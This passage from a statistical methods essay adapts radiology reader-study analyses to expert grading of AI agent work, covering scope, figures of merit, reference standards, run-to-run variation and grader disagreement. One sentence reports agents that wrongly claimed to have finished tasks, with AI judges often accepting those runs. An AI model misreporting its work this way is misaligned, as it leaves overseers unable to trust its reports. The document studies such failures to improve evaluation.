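Treating readers or cases as fixed changes the denominator here too. For Van Dyke's data, the p-values agree with those from the pseudovalues, and the table also gives the intervals. I calculated its last two rows from the published components.

| Scope | Denominator | p | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers and cases random | MS(T*R) + r × max(Cov2 − Cov3, 0) | 0.052 | −0.0004 to 0.088 |
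| Readers fixed, cases random | var(error) − Cov1 + (r − 1) × max(Cov2 − Cov3, 0) | 0.02 | 0.007 to 0.080 |
| Readers random, cases fixed | MS(T*R) | 0.04 | 0.003 to 0.085 |

With readers fixed, MS(T*R) drops out, so the width of the interval doesn't depend on whether the radiologists' true gains agree. The test uses a chi-squared distribution, in effect an F with infinite denominator degrees of freedom. In agent grading, treating readers as fixed suits a company whose own panel of five graders will do all its future grading. The company could claim that the panel would find the new agent better on other tasks of the same kind, but not that its customers' experts would agree.

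With cases fixed, the analysis becomes the paired t-test on five gains, and its conclusion covers other graders judging these same episodes. Hillis and Schartz suggest treating cases as fixed when the "test" is a characteristic of the reader, such as being a resident or a qualified radiologist. An equivalent study for agents would test whether generalists grade a fixed set of episodes as accurately as specialists. Treating episodes as fixed is less suitable when someone uses a benchmark to claim that an agent is good at accounting, because that claim also covers accounting tasks outside the benchmark.

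Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, before generalizing to the populations of both readers and cases. With fewer, they advise treating readers as fixed, so that the conclusions apply only to those readers. They also complain that published studies too often omit which populations their conclusions cover. Evaluators should decide this before seeing the data, because Van Dyke's results are significant under two of the three possible scopes, and an evaluator could otherwise choose one of those to report a significant difference.

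### An expert evaluation that resamples questions

Evaluations of AI systems usually don't describe their scope in these terms, but the way they compute intervals determines it. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 American physicians compare answers from three general-purpose models and OpenEvidence, a tool built for clinicians. Each answer responded to a single clinical question and was much shorter than an agent episode. The physicians made 1,156 blinded comparisons on 620 questions, each between a random pair of tools. The main measure was the "win difference", the percentage of comparisons a tool won minus the percentage it lost.

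OpenEvidence had a win difference of 24.7 points for accuracy, with a 95% interval of 18.4 to 30.8. Feng and colleagues obtained the interval by resampling questions, keeping all the ratings of a question together. In radiology's terms, this treats questions as random and physicians as fixed, so the interval shows how the result might vary with other questions but not with other physicians.

They knew this and ran a separate check that held the questions fixed and resampled the physicians. The interval for OpenEvidence's accuracy was almost identical, 18.4 to 30.7. But neither interval allows for new questions and new physicians at once. The variance formula gives a rough upper limit on the width of an interval that does. Resampling questions captures var(T*C) / c plus the remainder, and resampling physicians captures var(T*R) / r plus the remainder. Adding the two variances counts the remainder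 twice, so the sum should be somewhat too large. For OpenEvidence's accuracy, it gives an interval of about 16 to 33 points, still far from zero (my arithmetic, approximate because the study was not fully crossed).

Closer results are more fragile. Claude Opus 4.8 had a win difference of −8.6 for how easily physicians could verify its answers, with a question-resampled interval of −16.6 to −0.6. The combined interval could stretch from about −20 to 2 (own arithmetic), which includes zero. The physician-resampled analysis also changed some of the estimates themselves. For example, Claude Opus 4.8's win difference for accuracy fell from −1.5 to −7.5. Changing the unit of resampling should not do this, so the two analyses probably differed in some other way as well.

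Resampling physicians doesn't make them representative either. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians to recruit the 149, and about half of them already had accounts. A random-grader analysis extends the conclusion to physicians who would answer such an invitation, which may not be the population a hospital cares about.

### Testing the test

Most simulations of studies with equally accurate tests, including those behind the revised Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz procedure, use a generator that Roe and Metz published in 1997. It produces each rating by summing normal random draws for the reader, the case and their combinations with the test, plus noise, and it adds a fixed amount for diseased cases.

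The original Obuchowski–Rockette test did badly in such simulations because it used (t − 1)(r − 1) denominator degrees of freedom, which ignores the extra information in the covariance estimates. In *Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis*, Chakraborty recalls simulating 2,000 studies with equal tests. A sound method would have found a difference in about 100 of them, but the original method found none. The simulations in the 1995 paper had not revealed the problem. Chakraborty also recalls Robert Wagner saying, around 2001, that he doubted anyone could run a study as large as the published sample sizes for the original method required. Hillis's degrees of freedom fixed the error rate. For Van Dyke's study, they lower the p-value from 0.10 to 0.05 (own arithmetic).

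The two tests in the usual simulations have the same average AUC, but a particular reader may still do better with one of them, and a particular patient may look clearer on one of them. Hillis built a simulation in which the two tests are identical in every respect, so a reader's two ratings of a case differ only by noise. This case matters for grading because an evaluator may well compare nearly identical conditions, such as two versions of a grading screen or two releases of one agent. Across both kinds of simulation, with 3 to 10 readers and 50 or 100 cases, the average false-positive rate ranged from 4.1% to 6.4%, with the highest rates at three readers.

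These rates are reassuring for radiology, but the usual settings match some real studies poorly. Hillis reports that the 12 original Roe–Metz settings imply a gap of 0.05 to 0.29 between the Cov2 and Cov3 correlations. In the two real datasets he examines, the estimated gap is −0.02. In 20 analyses that Hillis and Schartz cite, it never exceeds 0.014, although all 20 draw on only two original studies. Van Dyke's 0.13 is inside the simulated range, but many studies compare tests that are much more alike. Hillis recommends new settings based on real data, and *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* shows how to derive them from a study's estimated variances and covariances. Agent evaluators could do the same with a pilot study in use A. The generator suits use B less well because it assumes that every case is either diseased or healthy.

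### Gallas's alternative

In 2006, Gallas proposed a method that needs no model of reader effects. The empirical AUC is an average of scores over pairs of patients. Statisticians call such an average over combinations of observations a U-statistic, and its variance has an exact formula. The formula combines average products of pair scores, such as how often two readers both rank the same pair correctly, or how often one reader correctly ranks two pairs that include the same diseased patient.

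Because diseased and healthy cases enter the formula separately, planners can easily size a study with a different mix of the two. The US Food and Drug Administration distributes iMRMC, a software package for the method. *Lesion detection in digital breast tomosynthesis* used it to compare two ways of viewing breast images, and *AI Enhances Lung Ultrasound Interpretation Across Clinicians with Varying Expertise Levels* used it to compare clinicians with and without AI help. The main restriction is that the figure of merit must be a U-statistic. This excludes the area under a fitted curve but allows a mean rating or a share of correct verdicts, since a plain average is the simplest U-statistic.

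Hillis advises against the method. He showed that with two tests and the empirical AUC, Gallas's F is the same as the Obuchowski–Rockette F without the max, provided the covariances come from an unbiased formula. When two tests are identical, Cov2 equals Cov3, so the estimated difference between them is negative about half the time. Sometimes it is negative enough to make the whole variance estimate negative, and then there is no usable F. In Hillis's simulations of identical tests with 50 cases, this happened in about 10% of studies with three readers and 1% with ten. It also happened with real data from Franken's four-reader study of newborns' images.

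Hillis helped to develop the Obuchowski–Rockette analysis, but his objection to Gallas's approach is sound for small studies of similar conditions. In those studies, Gallas's approach would need a rule for handling negative variance estimates and evidence that the rule works. Such estimates would rarely arise with ten graders and clearly different conditions. They are much more likely with three or four graders, so the Obuchowski–Rockette analysis is the safer choice for studies of that size.

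### Where agent studies would strain the analysis

Most agent studies would have fewer cases than the simulations did. Hillis's degrees of freedom allow for the uncertainty in MS(T*R) but treat Cov2 − Cov3 as known exactly. The chi-squared test for fixed readers treats all the covariances as known, which Hillis and Schartz justify by noting that studies typically have at least 50 cases. An agent study in which each grading takes an hour might have 20. In the invented study with four tasks, Hillis's formula gives 8 degrees of freedom, although four tasks are too few to estimate reliably how gains vary between tasks. The older Satterthwaite formula, which allows for the uncertainty in Cov2 − Cov3, gives about 3.9. With it, the interval for the new agent's advantage is −0.8 to 3.8 points instead of −0.4 to 3.4 (own arithmetic). There is little evidence that either formula works well at that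 size. A team with 20 or 30 episodes should simulate its own design before relying on a p-value near 0.05.

MS(T*R) is unreliable when there are few graders. With five readers it has four degrees of freedom, and under the model's assumptions a 95% interval for its true value runs from about 0.4 to 8 times the estimate (own arithmetic). The F-test accounts for this by requiring a larger F, but the estimate of var(T*R) is still very rough, so any plan for the next study that relies on it will be rough too.

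The assumption of equal covariances can fail if graders working with an AI assistant agree with each other more than unaided graders do, because Cov2 would then differ between the two conditions. In a fully crossed comparison of two conditions, this does not affect the variance of the average gain, which depends only on the averages of the covariances and so stays the same when three averages replace the 45 values (own derivation). Unequal covariances can still make the degrees of freedom wrong. They also affect the interval for a single condition, so the formula in *Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis* uses only that condition's data.

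The similarity between readers from one place, which Chakraborty warned about, is a more serious problem because the analysis cannot detect it. If all five graders learned to prefer one agent's style of report, their gains would all shift in the same direction. The shift would not show up in the spread between graders or in the covariances, which measure what changes when the episodes change. Detecting it would require graders from a different background.

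## What to measure when the cases are agent episodes

The Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz and Obuchowski–Rockette analyses work with almost any figure of merit, so the choice depends on the question and on what the evaluator knows about each episode.

| Figure of merit | What the evaluator must know about each episode | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | Whether it is sound or flawed | How well a grader ranks flawed work as more suspect than sound work |
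| Sensitivity and specificity | Whether it is sound or flawed | How often a grader rejects flawed work and accepts sound work |
| Mean squared error | A true score, such as the share of points earned | How far a grader's scores are from the truth |
| Location-based AUC | Where each flaw is | Whether a grader finds the flaws |
| Mean rating or pass rate | Nothing | How good graders think an agent's work is |
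| Win difference | Nothing | Which of two agents graders prefer |

### Measuring the grader's skill

AUC, sensitivity and specificity suit use A, where the question is whether graders judge better under one condition than another. Gallas describes reader studies that collect each answer in two steps. The radiologist first decides whether to call the patient back, then rates the case on a finer scale. The instructions tell radiologists to use the scale to rank cases, not to estimate probabilities. A grader could likewise decide whether to accept an episode or send it back, then rate how suspicious it looks.

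The rating matters because, with verdicts alone, the AUC reduces to the average of sensitivity and specificity (own derivation), which depends on how strict the grader is. An AI assistant that only made graders more suspicious could then look helpful. If a grader caught 60% of flawed work and cleared 90% of sound work without the assistant, then caught 80% and cleared 75% with it, the AUC would rise from 0.75 to 0.775, even if only the grader's strictness had changed.

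Many agent tasks don't divide neatly into sound and flawed. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office workflows in business software, one run earned 19 of 28 points because it completed the accounting and customer-record stages but failed the ticketing stage. A cutoff that labeled this run flawed would group it with runs that earned nothing. Gallas lists mean squared error among the suitable outcomes when readers measure a quantity. A grader who thought the run deserved 0.80 of the points, when it earned 0.68, would have a squared error of about 0.015. The crossed analysis can use the average of these errors over episodes just as it would use a mean rating.

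In use B, an agent's AUC measures how easily experts can tell its good work from its bad work. An agent that rarely fails could have a low AUC if its failures look like successes. Such failures are common enough to matter. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 AI models as judges of computer-using agents and found that the judges often accepted runs in which the agent wrongly claimed to have finished. An evaluator concerned with human oversight might want this AUC, but it is a poor measure of the quality of the agent's work.

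### Where the truth about an episode comes from

**Hidden tests** are automatic checks that neither the agent nor the grader sees. They can mark good work as failed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result, but failed the test. In another benchmark, a task asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests required a particular location. Tests can also pass bad work, since they check only what their writers thought of. Sun and colleagues found that even the best AI judges disagreed with existing benchmarks' checks on about a quarter of verdicts on desktop tasks, and either the judges or the checks could have been wrong.

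If the tests mislabel 10% of episodes, and these errors are independent of the graders' own mistakes, a perfect grader will appear right 90% of the time. A true gain of 10 points in accuracy will look like 8 (own arithmetic). Such errors make a study less sensitive but don't reverse its result.

**Planted flaws** let the evaluator know in advance what is wrong and where. In radiology, *Low tube voltage CT for improved detection of pancreatic cancer* used simulated tumours in a study with three readers and 100 cases, and analysed it with the Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz software. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* used synthetic nodules to compare a neural network with human readers. For an agent episode, the experimenter could break a formula in a sound spreadsheet. But if the record shows the agent entering the correct formula, a careful grader may notice the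 tampering. A natural mistake usually comes with the reasoning that led to it, which may make it more persuasive. The original work may also contain flaws that nobody planted, and finding one will count as a false alarm.

**Later outcomes** show what happened after the work was done. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, compared seven AI systems' answers on 32 real cases with the patients' documented course, including what surgeons found when they operated. For a coding agent, the outcome might be whether the team later had to undo the change. Outcomes take time and can depend on things no grader could have seen. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* included cancers found between screenings or at the next one. The AI tool marked nothing suspicious in 71.7% of these cases, compared with 93.0% of cancer-free cases and about 6% of cancers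 found at screening. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible at the time. Evaluators also see outcomes only for work that somebody used, so they never learn whether a rejected plan would have succeeded.

**A panel of experts** can judge almost any episode. Sun and colleagues had three annotators examine every step of each run. A unanimous verdict was final, and two senior reviewers discussed the others. Labelling 1,019 episodes took about 800 hours, or about 47 minutes each (own arithmetic). The panel also discarded episodes with quality problems, which can make a benchmark's cases clearer than those graders would meet in practice. Under one of the panel's rules, a correct answer counts as a failure if the agent did not obtain or verify it in the environment. Graders who don't know this rule will be marked wrong on such episodes, so a study should give them the panel's rules.

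### When the panel misses what the graders miss

A panel's mistakes are more dangerous than a hidden test's because they can match the mistakes of the graders under study. Suppose 60 of 100 episodes are sound, 30 have a flaw that every specialist notices, and 10 have a flaw that specialists with the same training overlook. The panel labels the 30 as flawed and the other 70 as sound, and so do unaided graders. Graders with a new AI assistant catch all 40 flawed episodes and accept all 60 sound ones.

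| | Sensitivity / specificity against the truth | Sensitivity / specificity against the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided graders | 75% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Graders with the assistant | 100% / 100% | 100% / 86% |

The assistant makes the graders perfect, but the study's result is that it makes them worse (own arithmetic). Adding graders or episodes would only make the wrong result look more certain. The variance formulas can't reveal this error, just as they can't reveal a preference that all the graders share.

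Sharma and colleagues' grading process only partly reduces this risk. An orthopaedic surgeon graded all 224 answers, and a panel of 19 physicians, mostly senior orthopaedic specialists, reviewed each grade. The reviewers could catch the surgeon's slips, but they were less likely to question a habit common to their specialty, and they were reviewing an existing grade. The patient's documented course provides some protection because it does not depend on the physicians' opinions.

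A panel is more useful if it knows things the graders don't, such as the results of hidden tests or the final state of the software the agent was using. It should include none of the study's graders and should not use the assistant under test. Dong and colleagues' study of teaching videos showed that a reference score can favour the AI if the person setting it has read the AI's commentary. Evaluators can also plant some flaws and analyse them separately. If graders with the assistant do better on planted flaws but worse when scored against the panel, the panel may be missing something.

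### Ratings and preferences

Mean ratings and pass rates need no reference standard, but they can lead to different conclusions about the same work. Sharma and colleagues' graders gave each free-response answer a pass or fail and separate scores from 1 to 5. DeepSeek Vision, one of the seven systems, tied for third on average accuracy score but tied for last on cases passed, with 5 of 32. The systems' pass counts ranged only from 5 to 8, which is too narrow a range to rank them. Still, a pass rate suits a decision about whether work is good enough to use, while a mean rating also captures differences among passes and among failures.

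In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees both agents' work on a task and says which is better. One judgment therefore covers both conditions, and the three-way model no longer fits, because neither agent has a score of its own. The right model follows from subtracting one agent's rating from the other's. The grader's general leniency, the task's general difficulty and the grader's generosity on that task are the same for both agents, so they cancel. Let D_jk be +1 if grader j prefers the new agent's work on task k, −1 if the grader prefers the old agent's, and 0 for a tie. Then

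D_jk = δ + G_j + K_k + (GK)_jk.

Here δ is the average preference for the new agent, G_j is grader j's particular taste for one agent, K_k is the extent to which task k favours one agent, and the last term is the remainder. The average of D_jk is the win difference that Feng and colleagues used for clinical AI tools. With r graders who each judge all c tasks, its variance is

var(G) / r + var(K) / c + var(GK) / (r × c).

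The test statistic is F = r × c × D̄² / [MS(G) + max(MS(K) − MS(GK), 0)], where D̄ is the win difference as a fraction and each mean square comes from the grader-by-task table. The degrees of freedom follow Hillis's formula, with MS(G) in place of MS(T*R).

Consider the invented study in which three graders rated two agents on four tasks. If each grader had instead chosen the agent they rated higher, the table would be:

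| Grader | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The new agent has 9 wins, 2 losses and a tie, a win difference of 58 percentage points. MS(G) is 1.08, MS(K) is 0.75 and MS(GK) is 0.42, so F is 2.9 and p is about 0.18 (own arithmetic), compared with about 0.10 for ratings. Preferences lose information because Grader 1's five-point gain on Task 1 counts the same as a one-point gain, but they don't require graders to use a scale consistently. The win difference also doesn't show whether either agent's work was acceptable, so graders could mark each piece pass or fail as well.

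Standard software can still run the analysis if the evaluator enters 1 for the winner, 0 for the loser and 0.5 for each side of a tie. F is the same because it depends only on differences between the two agents (own derivation). But the two entries in each comparison always sum to 1, so Cov1 is negative, and Cov3 is too whenever Cov2 is positive. Hillis and Schartz's sample-size method assumes that Cov3 is not negative, so these covariances should not be used in it unchanged.

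### Each agent makes its own run

In use A, both conditions show the same episode, as two scans show the same patient, so luck in the run raises Cov1, Cov2 and Cov3 equally and cancels from the comparison. In use B, each agent makes its own attempt at the task, so luck raises Cov2 but not Cov3. Adding graders cannot average out this luck, because they all see the same attempt by each agent.

The amount of luck varies widely:

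- Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, ten per task for each configuration. For one agent, about 53% of tasks would succeed at least once in five attempts and 15.5% would succeed every time. Five attempts would therefore give mixed results on about 37% of tasks (own arithmetic).
- *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. It failed every time on 83, succeeded every time on 10 and had mixed results on 35.
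- In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 desktop tasks five times each, and its score was identical across all five runs on 48 of them.
- In *SaaS-Bench*, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense task and 0.10 on another.

Luck seems to matter least when tasks are very easy or very hard for the agent. All four sources used automatic scores, but experts may notice differences between two runs that both pass, so their ratings could vary more than these figures suggest.

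Random variation in a system's answers can also be mistaken for an effect of the study's conditions. Sharma and colleagues gave each system six clinical scenarios in both multiple-choice and free-response form, and the verdict differed between the two forms in 16 of 42 pairs. They attribute this to the format, but a system can also change its answer when it gets the same question twice, so the pairs alone cannot separate the two causes.

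In the following invented example, four graders rate two agents from 1 to 10 on 20 tasks, with one run per agent and task. The variances are:

- 0.2 for test-by-reader interaction
- 0.6 for lasting differences in which agent suits a task
- 1.2 for run luck
- 1.0 for the remainder.

Cov2 − Cov3 is (0.6 + 1.2) / 20 = 0.09, three times what it would be without luck. The variance of the difference between the agents is

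2 × [0.2 / 4 + (0.6 + 1.2) / 20 + 1.0 / 80] = 0.305,

which gives a standard error of 0.55 points. Luck accounts for 39% of the variance. The table compares ways to improve the study (own arithmetic).

| Design | Gradings | Agent runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 graders, 20 tasks, one run | 160 | 40 | 0.55 |
| 8 graders, 20 tasks, one run | 320 | 40 | 0.49 |
| 4 graders, 40 tasks, one run | 320 | 80 | 0.45 |
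| 4 graders, 20 tasks, two runs, each grader judges both | 320 | 80 | 0.48 |
| 4 graders, 20 tasks, a different run for each grader | 160 | 160 | 0.46 |

Doubling the tasks is the best use of 160 extra gradings, because new tasks average out both luck and the lasting differences between tasks. Even with unlimited graders, the standard error on 20 tasks would still be 0.42. The fourth row assumes the whole remainder is fresh noise in each run, so a real study might gain slightly less.

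In the last design, every grader judges the same tasks but sees separate runs. Luck then averages out over graders as well as tasks, which makes the study almost as precise as one with twice the gradings. In radiology this would mean scanning each patient again for every reader, which is impractical, but an extra agent run needs no expert time. The usual F-test still applies because luck becomes part of the remainder. However, the evaluator can't tell whether two graders disagree about the work or saw different work. Having all graders judge a few of the same runs would help.

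More runs of the same tasks don't replace more tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of five tasks. Its lead on one of those tasks was 0.300, which adds 0.06 to the five-task average, more than the whole lead (own arithmetic). The author then ran each configuration three times but averaged the repeats into one score per task, which left five paired observations and four degrees of freedom. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) used 52 runs per pairing on a single task, which measures variation between runs well but cannot show how the agents compare on other tasks.

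Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a 2-point gain in success rate takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. A standard formula gives the same numbers when the spread between runs of the whole benchmark is 1.5 points (own arithmetic). The estimates therefore apply to gains on the same 500 tasks and do not allow for a different choice of tasks. Before looking at the results, the evaluator should decide which runs the graders will see. Picking each agent's best run would measure how well it does when it has several attempts and someone picks the best one.

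### Several flaws in one episode

With an ordinary AUC, a grader who rejects a flawed episode for the wrong reason gets full credit. In *The FROC paradigm and visual search*, Chakraborty points out the same problem in radiology. A radiologist who marks healthy tissue in a patient with a tumour elsewhere counts as correct. This makes experts harder to distinguish from novices, so studies need more readers and cases.

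Free-response ROC (FROC) analysis addresses this by letting readers mark as many suspicious places as they like and rate each one. A mark earns credit only if it is close enough to a real lesion (Chakraborty, 2013, *A brief history of FROC paradigm data analysis*). The name comes from a 1961 experiment in which listeners pressed a button whenever they heard a brief tone in noise, without knowing how many tones to expect or when. Grading an agent episode resembles this task because the flaws also occur at unknown points in a sequence.

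The equivalent of a marked lesion would be a marked step, or a short series of steps, with a rating and a few words on what went wrong. In a finished product, the expert could mark a spreadsheet cell or some lines of code. The evaluator then has to decide how close a mark must be to the fault to count. For a round lesion 10 mm wide, Chakraborty suggests accepting marks within 10 mm of its centre, but he treats the limit as a clinical decision and recommends asking an independent radiologist about doubtful marks. For an episode, a reasonable rule is to accept a mark if the person repairing the work could find the fault from it.

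An error in an episode can also cause later ones. If an agent misreads a date at step 5, the total at step 30 will be wrong. The evaluator could treat the misreading and its consequences as one flaw and accept a mark on any of them, or accept only a mark on the original error. Annotators may disagree about where an error began, though, and some flaws, such as a check the agent never made, have no location. Instead of marking locations, graders could rate each of the task's requirements separately, as readers rate each part of an image in radiology's region-of-interest method.

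The score most suited to several flaws is the area under the weighted alternative FROC curve, which *FROC vs. wAFROC* recommends over the common practice of reporting sensitivity at a given number of false marks. The vertical axis shows the share of flaws found, with weights that add up to 1 within each episode, so that an episode with ten flaws counts no more than an episode with one. The weights can also reflect severity. The horizontal axis shows the share of sound episodes with a false mark. For an invented grader:

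| Episode | Flaws | Grader's marks | Highest rating | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | One flaw, rated 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Q | 1 | The flaw, rated 3 | 3 | 1 |
| R | 1 | A sound step, rated 4 | 4 | 0.33 |
| S | 0 | None | none | – |
| T | 0 | A sound step, rated 2 | 2 | – |
| U | 0 | None | none | – |

A flaw's credit is the share of sound episodes whose highest false mark is rated below the flaw, with half credit for a tie. An unmarked flaw ties with an unmarked sound episode, so the unmarked flaw in R ties with S and U and ranks below T, for a credit of 1/3. In P, one flaw gets 1 and the other 1/3, for an average of 0.67. The grader's score is the mean of the three episodes' credits, 0.67. The ordinary AUC, which uses only the highest rating in each episode, would be a perfect 1, even though the grader missed two of the four flaws (own arithmetic).

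The wrong mark on R does not lower this grader's score because the calculation only counts false marks on sound episodes. *Extracolonic Findings*, a study of abdominal scans, counted false marks on all cases because it had very few normal ones. Doing the same here would lower the score to 0.60, and it may suit agent studies in which most episodes contain some flaw.

Hillis and Schartz's method accepts free-response scores as a figure of merit, and the jackknife works as before. The same marks can also give case-level results. *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* reports sensitivity by case and by location, along with both kinds of area under the curve.

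Hillis, Chakraborty and Orton (2017) say in *ROC or FROC?* that the choice between the two methods depends on the research question. If graders only decide whether to accept an episode, one rating is enough, and marking steps would waste expert time. The location of an error matters when someone will act on the grader's comments, for example to repair the work or train the agent, because a grader who rightly rejects an episode but blames the wrong step would lead them to correct the wrong step.

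## How much expert graders of agent work differ from one another

To plan a study, an evaluator has to guess how much the graders will differ, whichever figure of merit is used. The Obuchowski–Rockette model uses four numbers for this. The first, var(T*R), measures how much the gain from one condition to the other varies among graders. The other three, var(error), Cov1 and Cov2 − Cov3, describe the noise in the graders' figures of merit and shrink as a study adds episodes. Adding episodes does not shrink var(T*R), and only adding graders reduces its effect. Of the four numbers, var(T*R) is also the hardest to find, because evaluations of agents usually publish agreement rates instead.

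### Why an agreement rate is not enough

Suppose two graders each pass or fail an old and a new agent's work on the same ten tasks. The table gives three invented versions of this study, and in each one the graders disagree on 4 of the 20 verdicts.

| Source of the disagreement | Grader 1 passes (old, new) | Grader 2 passes (old, new) | Gains | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered differences | 5, 7 | 5, 7 | +2 and +2 | 80% | 0.58 |
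| Grader 2 is stricter | 6, 8 | 4, 6 | +2 and +2 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Each grader favours a different agent | 4, 8 | 6, 6 | +4 and 0 | 80% | 0.58 |

Kappa is the share of possible agreement beyond chance that two graders reach. It accounts for how often each grader says "pass", but not for which agent gets the passes. Grader 2's strictness cancels out of the gains, but in the last row the differences between the graders don't cancel. Another pair of graders might find a large gain or none, even though the agreement rate and kappa are the same as in the first row (own arithmetic).

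Another common statistic, the intraclass correlation (ICC), is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things judged. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026), 117 crowd workers rated transcripts of 200 conversations about films on 18 qualities. A simple ICC was zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. A model with a separate term for each worker's strictness gave ICCs of 0.12 to 0.30.

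Müller and colleagues conclude that differences in the workers' strictness had hidden their agreement, but their second measure also counts strictness as noise. When workers get conversations at random, the two measures should nearly match, as they did for the remaining quality (0.22 on both). The zeros look more like a fault in fitting the simple model, which anyone can check because the team released its ratings. The values are of little use for planning an agent study because the workers were not experts and the conversations were between people.

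### Radiology's values

Hillis and Schartz's planning advice draws on error correlations that Rockette and colleagues estimated in 20 analyses of data from only two original studies. The correlation between one reader's errors under two tests, Cov1 divided by var(error), ranged from 0.35 to 0.59, so a large part of a reader's error cancels when the same reader judges the same cases under both tests. In the same 20 analyses, the difference between the other two correlations stayed close to zero.

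In Van Dyke's data, the same-reader correlation is 0.43, which is within that range, but the gap is 0.13. With five readers, the cases' contribution to the variance of the average gain is proportional to 1 − 0.43 + 4 × 0.13, or 1.09. A planner who assumed a gap of zero would have used 0.57 instead, and so allowed for about half of the variance due to the cases (own arithmetic).

These are reasonable starting values in use A because the design matches radiology's. In use B, a gap near zero is hard to defend because luck in the agents' runs widens the gap.

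### Agreement and grading time in agent studies

Three sources report how often people agree when they judge agents' work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues had experts compare models' work with professionals'. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had three evaluators judge each AI attempt at one of 240 projects that freelancers had done, such as animations and architectural drawings. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 22 computer-science graduate students to find where failed agent runs went wrong.

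| Study | Judgment | Agreement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Is the model's work better than the professional's? | 70.8% | Over an hour |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Is the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's? | 94.4% | 11.4 minutes |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Which of two AIs' work is better, or neither? | 56.9% | 17.4 minutes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Which role in the agent team caused the failure? | 66.1% | Not given |
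| Zhang and colleagues | At which exact step did it begin? | 40.3% | Not given |

The 94.4% agreement is the highest in the table but may be the least impressive, because none of the 2025 agents that Mazeika and colleagues tested completed more than 2.5% of the projects. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree about 95% of the time. If the 94.4% counts pairs among the three evaluators, about 8% of deliverables received a split vote, while under 2% passed on average (own arithmetic). The evaluators agreed easily on the many clearly bad deliverables and much less on those that had a chance of passing.

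The two preference figures are not directly comparable because they treat ties differently. Patwardhan and colleagues' 70.8% includes half credit when one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner, while Mazeika and colleagues' 56.9% includes none. Mazeika and colleagues also report that evaluators picked opposite winners 5.9% of the time. Giving half credit for the remaining disagreements would raise their agreement to about 75%, slightly above the 70.8% (own arithmetic).

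Chance agreement also depends on the model. Ignoring ties, two experts who chose at random, each favoring the model at its overall win rate, would agree half the time if the model matched professionals and 78% of the time if it won an eighth of its comparisons, which was roughly GPT-4o's rate (own arithmetic). This probably partly explains why Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest models. When they asked other experts to re-rate work by GPT-5 that had lost, the experts preferred it to the professional's work in 23% of the new ratings.

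If each preference is scored +1, 0 or −1, as in the win difference, half the average squared difference between two evaluators in *Remote Labor Index* is about 0.30. This is the sum of var(G), which reflects each grader's lasting preference for one agent, and var(GK), which reflects scatter from task to task. Even a carefully reported agreement rate doesn't separate the two, so it leaves a wide range of possible study plans.

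If five graders judge 40 tasks each and the 0.30 variance is all random scatter from task to task, it adds about 4 points to the standard error of the win difference. If a third of it instead comes from graders consistently preferring one model, the 0.30 adds about 15 points (own arithmetic). Such preferences are plausible because graders can sometimes tell which model produced the work. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from file names, but Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

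Zhang and colleagues' figures come from 310 pairs of judgments on 294 runs that more than one student annotated. They measure a different kind of disagreement, about where an error lies, so they are relevant to the location-based scores that some evaluators may want. Counting answers up to five steps apart as agreement raised the agreement rate only from 40.3% to 50.3%, and 38.1% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. The students tended either to pick nearly the same place or to blame different parts of the run, so a wider tolerance would not raise agreement much.

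Agreement on roles is less impressive than it looks, because always naming the most common role for each type of task would match the final labels 40.3% of the time. A random guess at the step would almost never be right, since the runs averaged 156 steps. The students knew that each run had failed and were looking for the cause. Graders who must first decide whether a run failed have a harder job and might agree less.

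Time per judgment varies at least as much as agreement. Mazeika and colleagues asked evaluators to stop after 20 minutes for a pass-or-fail judgment and after 30 for a preference. They expect agreement to fall as AI work gets more complex, and suggest countering this with longer evaluations and more experienced evaluators.

Experts in *GDPval* took 109 minutes on average the first time they graded a task. The overall average was lower, but still more than an hour, probably because experts don't have to reread the request and its files when they grade the same task again. Grading a second agent's work on a familiar task may therefore cost much less than grading work on a new task, and a budget that uses the same price for every grading will overstate the cost of adding agents or repeated runs.

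### One strict reviewer

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, directly measured how reviewers differed in strictness when grading an AI agent that conducts job interviews by voice and video for a recruitment firm. Between March and August 2026, the firm's reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches against a list of possible faults. From late May, two reviewers split each batch. Reviewer B's scores on the overall index were 0.79 standard deviations lower than Reviewer A's (standard error 0.05).

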